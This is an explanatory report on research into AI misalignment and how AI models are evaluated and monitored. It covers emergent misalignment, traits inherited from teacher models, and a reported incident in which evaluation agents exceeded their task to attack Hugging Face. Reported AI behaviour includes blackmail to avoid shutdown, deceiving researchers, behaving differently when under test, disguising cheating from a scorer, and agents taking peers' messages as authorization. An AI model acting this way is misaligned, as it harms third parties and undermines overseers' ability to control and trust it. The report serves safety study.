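The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the data, the model and the questions. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner and colleagues, 2025) describes small models that gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and coherent ones 99% of the time, compared with 6% and 69% for earlier versions. The effect also appeared in a model with only half a billion parameters, and after training a single rank-1 LoRA update. However, a reader commenting on the researchers' post objected that the most dramatic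 early rates came from hand-picked questions, or from questions whose format resembled the training data. On a cleaner test, the rate for one Qwen model was only 4% to 5%.

EMERGE's results support part of this objection. The usual test has eight questions and gives one overall rate, which reflects fairly well how much a model has changed but is a poor guide to which behaviors changed. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code gave a rate of 0.00 on the usual test but shifted discrimination by 0.18. Among pairs of tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior.

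The next table shows shifts for some of the models, averaged over the 13 datasets. The average column covers all eight behaviors.

| Model | Average | Deception | Discrimination | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.698 | 0.438 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.333 | 0.127 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.207 | 0.116 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.014 | 0.011 |
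| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | −0.001 | 0.000 |

Control models trained on good answers hardly changed, so the bad answers caused the changes in the other models. The results don't show that newer models are immune, even though the two newest changed least. The training may have had less effect on Qwen3.8 because the LoRA updates could not reach some of the components that carry information between tokens in 48 of its 64 layers, and Gemma 4 still became much more deceptive. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, and Ministral's loss of ability may explain some of its high score.

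#### Why does it happen?

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal signals into separate features. Of GPT-4o's 2.1 million features, the one that best controlled the misalignment was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding this "toxic persona" feature to the original model's signals made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. On this account, pre-training taught the model to imitate many characters, including bad ones. Training on bad answers then strengthens a bad character, because that is an efficient way to fit those answers, and the model also takes on the rest of that character's behavior.

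The same feature could give an early warning of misalignment. It became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the model still scored zero on the misalignment test.

Giordani argues that narrow fine-tuning erodes the good behavior that earlier training put in place. Erosion cannot be the whole cause, because Wang and colleagues saw equally strong effects after supervised fine-tuning of a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. It may still explain some cases. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on real people's answers to chemistry questions. The most downvoted answers did more harm, but even the most upvoted ones caused some broad misalignment, which is unlikely to come from the model adopting a wicked character.

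Neither account explains why training doesn't find the narrow solution of behaving badly only about cars or code. Soligo and colleagues found that models can learn it, but that the general solution is more stable and more efficient. Zhang and colleagues tried several learning-rate schedules, and none clearly reduced the broad harm while fitting the training data equally well. They also found that a model's internal signals before tuning predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in how harmful its answers to different questions later became. The starting model therefore seems to partly determine how the tuned model behaves where the training examples don't specify it.

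These explanations can all be partly true. The persona account has the best causal evidence, because changing the feature changed the behavior, but that experiment tested only one family of models.

### Traits inherited from a teacher

Emergent misalignment experiments use deliberately bad data, but in June 2026 Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* described unwanted traits that came from ordinary post-training. The same team had already found that most safety-relevant traits in Gemini came from pre-training and SFT together, rather than from later stages such as reinforcement learning, though it cautioned that this may not hold for other models.

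The researchers studied three traits:

- *Date confusion*: Gemini doubts that the year is really 2026 when summarizing documents from that year.
- *Blackmail*: Gemini resorts to blackmail in a highly contrived fictional test. Models from several companies have done this in similar tests to avoid a shutdown, as Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues recount in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026).
- *Negative emotion*: Gemini expresses distress when someone keeps telling it that it is wrong.

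#### Finding the source

Gemini 3 Flash had these traits after its normal SFT, while the open model Olmo 3 did not. To find out why, the researchers trained several copies of the pre-trained Gemini 3 Flash on the same 10,000 prompts from Olmo's SFT data, but with answers from different *teachers*, the models that write the training answers. One copy learned from Gemini 3.1 Pro, one from Kimi K2.5, one from GLM 5.1 and one from the original Olmo answers, which QwQ 32B and DeepSeek R1 had written.

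Date confusion and blackmail persisted in copies trained on Gemini's answers but not in those trained on the original Olmo answers. Copies trained on Kimi's and GLM's answers followed the same pattern. The starting model and the prompts were identical, so the answers must have caused the difference. Negative emotion, however, fell when the researchers replaced Gemini's usual prompts with Olmo's, and the choice of teacher had little effect on it.

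They then looked for the answers responsible. For date confusion, they picked out the 734 prompts where either teacher's answer mentioned a date. For blackmail, they used the 540 where either answer involved role-play. They switched the teacher for those prompts or dropped the prompts, with the following results.

| The selected 5% to 7% of prompts | All other prompts | Trait after training |
|---|---|---|
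| Gemini's answers | Olmo answers | Present |
| Olmo answers | Gemini's answers | Absent |
| Dropped | Gemini's answers | Present |
| Dropped | Olmo answers | Absent |

The third row matters most to developers. Filtering normally means deleting the examples that seem to cause a problem, but here that had almost no effect. Replacing the same examples with another teacher's answers removed the trait, probably because the new answers show the model what to do when a date comes up. If the examples are only deleted, the model does something close to what it learned from Gemini's other answers.

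Blackmail was especially easy to pass on. Training on Gemini's answers to 89 safety-related prompts, less than 1% of the data, increased blackmail. The researchers suggest that Gemini blackmails because it tends to role-play, so training on answers that teach role-play would also teach blackmail.

#### What remains unexplained

The researchers considered seven reasons why filtering might fail. The table shows how each stands for date confusion and blackmail.

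| Possible explanation | Status |
|---|---|
| Mild examples of the trait get past the filter | Still possible |
| The model infers one assistant character from all the answers, and that character has the trait | Still possible |
| Pre-training contains a ready-made "Gemini" character, which the answers call up | A simple version is unlikely, because the three traits behave differently |
| Hidden signals pass between models that began with the same weights | Unlikely, because teacher and student began with different weights |
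| The prompts leave the behavior open | Not the main cause, because the teacher mattered with the same prompts |
| Certain prompts cause the trait whatever the answer | Not the main cause, for the same reason |
| Pre-training fixed the trait permanently | Ruled out, because other answers removed it |

The first two are hard to separate. When the researchers mixed the two sets of answers at random, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share, which is consistent with both. Blackmail rose with less Gemini data, and more erratically. The teachers showed more date confusion than their students but less blackmail, so the students did not simply copy their teachers' traits.

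The blackmail results need the most caution. The scenario is artificial, and Olmo may have avoided blackmail only because it almost never noticed the opportunity. The date-confusion results are cleaner and are enough to show that deleting the obvious examples can fail in a real company's model.

Filtering can also miss harmful training data, because a set of examples can cause harm even when none of them looks bad on its own. Domingues and colleagues cite studies that produced emergent misalignment by training on individually harmless examples, such as ones expressing aesthetic preferences. Developers should therefore test the trained model as well as the data.

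### What the remedies fix

A penalty on drifting from the original model can keep a change narrow if it applies to the right prompts. The research update *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* describes models that gave bad medical advice but behaved normally on other subjects, because a KL penalty preserved their behavior outside medicine. In InstructGPT, the penalty applied to the training prompts themselves and recovered lost skills poorly. Developers have to decide which other behavior to protect, so the penalty may not help with a side effect nobody expected.

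More training can also reverse emergent misalignment. When Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o they had trained on insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice lowered the score to 0.5%, but that model remained more likely to write insecure code. Good data on another subject may therefore suppress the broad misalignment without removing the original tendency.

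This recovery may be less dependable than it looks. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen 2.5 14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. Forty safe examples seemed to realign the model, which then resisted the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the model again. The study covers only one model and does not refute the GPT-4o result, but anyone testing a fix should match the length of the good and bad answers.

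In *inoculation prompting*, the developer adds an instruction during the original training that asks for the bad behavior, such as "You are a malicious evil assistant", and leaves it out when people use the model. Because the instruction already prompts the bad answers, training puts less pressure on the model to change how it behaves without the instruction. According to *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*, the method greatly reduced misaligned responses on the original tests, and Anthropic used it to stop reward hacking from spreading into wider misbehavior. The post notes that most of the tasks were simple, so the method may not work as well when the unwanted behavior is harder to describe.

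To reduce sycophancy, some researchers use *consistency training*, which teaches a model to give the same answer whether or not a prompt contains a misleading cue, such as the user's opinion. In most versions, developers generate the target answers once, before training starts. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) instead use answers the model generates during training, and report better safety with little loss of ability. But consistency is only good if the underlying behavior is good. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) warns that the method can make existing faults harder to remove.

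Changing the teacher fixed date confusion and blackmail in Google DeepMind's experiments, which makes it the best-supported remedy for inherited traits. But the new teacher has traits of its own, which the model may inherit instead. Replacing only the answers that cause a problem carries less of this risk than replacing them all.

Some fixes only hide the fault. Domingues and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which models passed the standard tests after a fix but misbehaved again in certain contexts. A fix is also more tuning, so it can have side effects. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* described AI systems that found ways to correct misaligned models, but acknowledged that the corrections might have damaged unmeasured abilities. It also did not test whether the corrections would survive a long period of further reinforcement learning. After applying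 a fix, a developer should therefore repeat the whole before-and-after comparison, including the tests that the model passed the first time.

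## Judging a model ready and watching it in use

After testing a model and fixing the faults found, a developer has to decide whether to release it. A passed test helps, but it only puts an upper limit on how often the model is likely to fail. Rare failures add up when many people use a model. At 10 million requests a day, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 produces 1,000 failures a day.

### What a clean test proves

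Suppose a model has the same probability *p* of failing on every trial, whatever happened on the others. Its chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean test leaves reasonably plausible:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If a model completes *n* trials without a failure, a developer can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, the limit is about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials. If one trial fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the developer needs about 47,000 trials in total to support the same claim.

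The trials also have to be independent. A developer could reach 30,000 trials by running 300 prompts 100 times each, but if failures depend mostly on the prompt, the test covers only 300 cases and the limit is closer to 1%. If the grader misses half of the failures, the limit doubles to 6/*n*.

Passing a test is also weaker evidence when a developer has tested many versions of a model. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions, all with a failure rate right at the limit. Each has a 5% chance of a clean test, so there is a 64% chance that at least one passes by luck. A developer who keeps retraining until a version passes should test that version again on new trials.

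### When real use differs from the test

Even 30,000 clean trials support the claim only if the test tasks resemble what people will ask the model to do. Suppose the test contains only tasks that the model can complete, but 1% of real tasks are impossible, and the model breaks its rules on 5% of the impossible ones. Those tasks alone would cause 5 failures in every 10,000 tasks, five times the limit the developer claimed. More trials of the original kind would not reveal this.

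The software around the model can matter just as much. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of how readily a model breaks into computer systems it should leave alone. Adding ChatGPT's usual system message and surrounding software could cut the rate more than 100-fold. In that case real use was safer than the bare test, but a business that writes its own system message can't assume it will get the same benefit.

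A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that Apollo Research, an outside tester, found that GPT-6 Astra falsified data much less than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but that Astra's reasoning mentioned being under evaluation substantially more often. OpenAI acknowledges that this awareness limits what its alignment tests show. If a model recognized 90% of 30,000 clean trials as tests and behaved well in those only because it recognized them, the other 3,000 would support a limit on its failure rate no lower than 1 in 1,000. The tester might not know which 3,000 they were, because a model can recognize a test without writing that it has.

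One remedy is to make tests more like ordinary work. OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent, and GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence of improvement on that kind of work. But a customer can't work out from this ratio how often either model misbehaves, and OpenAI's own coding tasks may differ a lot from a hospital's or a bank's.

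### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Reuters reported that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that, in internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and attempted actions beyond its assigned tasks.

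OpenAI had commercial reasons to release the model, since people expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. That ability also makes it more dangerous for a model to exceed its instructions, because nobody is checking each step. The decision shows that a developer's own tests can stop a release. It also had stronger evidence behind it than a decision to release would have had, since repeated deception in tests is direct evidence of a fault, while a clean result would only have shown that any fault was limited.

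OpenAI tightened its requirements in August, after some of its agents broke into another company's systems in July. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For models in Astra's class, the rule covers all other tool use too. OpenAI has also built more controls to keep higher-risk work off the internet, and is investing in automated tests in which its own models check those controls. In August it was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until smaller ones gave more evidence of alignment. It said this work had brought significant costs and delays to its research.

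Rules for training and evaluation matter because a model can do harm without being released to the public. In the July incident, most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

### Agents that exceeded their authority

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures how well models can exploit software flaws. Each agent had instructions to attack one program through one specified flaw, and OpenAI meant the agents to work separately. Instead, about 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report by a team from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

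The agents seem to have understood their instructions. One wrote in its reasoning that the user "only authorizes target server". Others noted that the attack was outside the task or asked whether it was ethical, but Wijk and colleagues found that such doubts rarely changed what the agents did. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Of the 533 agents using the board before the attack grew, over 90% joined the attack.

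Some agents treated messages from other agents as permission. In an example from OpenAI, an agent paused because it recognized that its instructions covered the target program but not Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorization and continued, although the second had no authority to give it. Chen and colleagues cite this failure as a reason to train models on conflicting instructions.

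Mistaken permission was probably not the main cause, though. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and each could have more than one. Ninety-seven were labeled as trying to learn about or gain access to the program that would score their work, and 25 as following an assignment from another agent or taking a share of divided work. The researchers did not check these labels closely, but the difference is large.

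Messages from other agents sometimes prevented harm, too. One agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, but dropped the idea after another agent vetoed it. Teaching agents to ignore each other completely would lose this benefit. It might be better to let other agents narrow what an agent may do, but allow only the user or developer to widen it.

The tasks made the problem worse. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an evaluation with only solvable tasks might have missed the behavior. OpenAI is now expanding training that rewards agents for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping.

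Expecting a check on their behavior did not make the agents obey, either. They thought the scoring program would read the record of their actions and disqualify cheats, so many looked for ways to make cheating look legitimate. OpenAI's version did not run this check. The investigators found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

These findings come from three investigators who spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze the transcripts. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that same model, and the investigators can't rule out that it misled them. OpenAI also chose the dates they could examine, and the investigation's scope didn't include how the behavior arose in training. The agents' words are strong evidence that some knew they were exceeding their instructions,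 but the counts of motives are less certain.

### Noticing in time

OpenAI already monitored models' reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may overstate how much warning monitoring would give of the next incident, because OpenAI drew on this one to improve the monitor it used to review past runs.

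An alert also has to reach someone who understands it. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not know how significant this was. The company has since set up its monitors to send alerts automatically. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they must pause the activity.

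False alarms make monitoring harder. Suppose a company runs a million agent tasks a day, 1 in 10,000 involves serious misbehavior, and the monitor catches every case but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Staff would receive about 1,100 alerts a day, of which only 100 would be real. They might tire of false alarms and start dismissing alerts, and raising the threshold would let some real cases through. Monitoring also depends on reasoning that shows what a model is doing, and that reasoning is becoming less dependable in the newest models.

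### Comparing models from outside

Testers outside the AI companies also measure how often models cheat. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope or the rules explicitly prohibit it, in tests where nobody prompted the model to cheat. An automated monitor looks for such actions in the model's reasoning and behavior, but it may miss some, so UK AISI treats its rates as lower bounds. Rates from two testers are comparable only if their definitions of cheating and their monitors are similar.

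The number of scenarios matters too, even if each one is run many times. Suppose a tester runs each of 25 scenarios the same number of times. A model that cheats in 1% of all runs could be cheating in 25% of runs in one scenario and never in the others. A customer whose work resembled that scenario would see cheating much more often than 1% of the time. A difference of up to 4 percentage points between two models could also come from a single scenario. But a model with a rate of 60% must have cheated in at least 15 of the 25 scenarios, so its problem would be widespread.

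If the scenarios are a random sample, a model that cheated in none of the 25 could still cheat in up to 11% of similar situations, by the exact form of the rule of three. But testers usually choose situations in which cheating is tempting, so the measured rates may well be higher than in everyday work. The rates are more useful for telling very good models from very bad ones than for predicting how often a model will cheat in a particular job.

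A low cheating rate is also not a general measure of control, because a model could stay within its permissions and still change what the user asked for without saying so, as the two Claude models often did in AlShikh's work orders. A buyer who wants contracts drafted as requested should give more weight to a test for such changes.

### Using tests and incidents together

Developers can test a model before anyone else has it, with full access to its reasoning and training. Only OpenAI could have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra at that stage. But a developer chooses which tests to run and which results to publish, and it loses money when a model fails. Outside testers have less reason to favor one company and can put competing companies' models through the same scenarios, but they often have to wait for a release and usually can't see how a company trained its model.

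Incidents can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for, but they are poor evidence of how often those failures happen. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July evaluation, but the exact number is not public, and nobody can count the incidents that went unnoticed elsewhere. METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones, ideally with independent researchers, to find out what motivated the behavior and how training produced it.

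Such an investigation can also lead to a test that the developer lacked. OpenAI built its measure of how readily models break into other systems only after the July incident, and that measure showed the 100-fold effect of ChatGPT's usual setup. A developer can now run this test on each new model before staff start using the model, although a model trained to pass the test will have to be tested on new scenarios.
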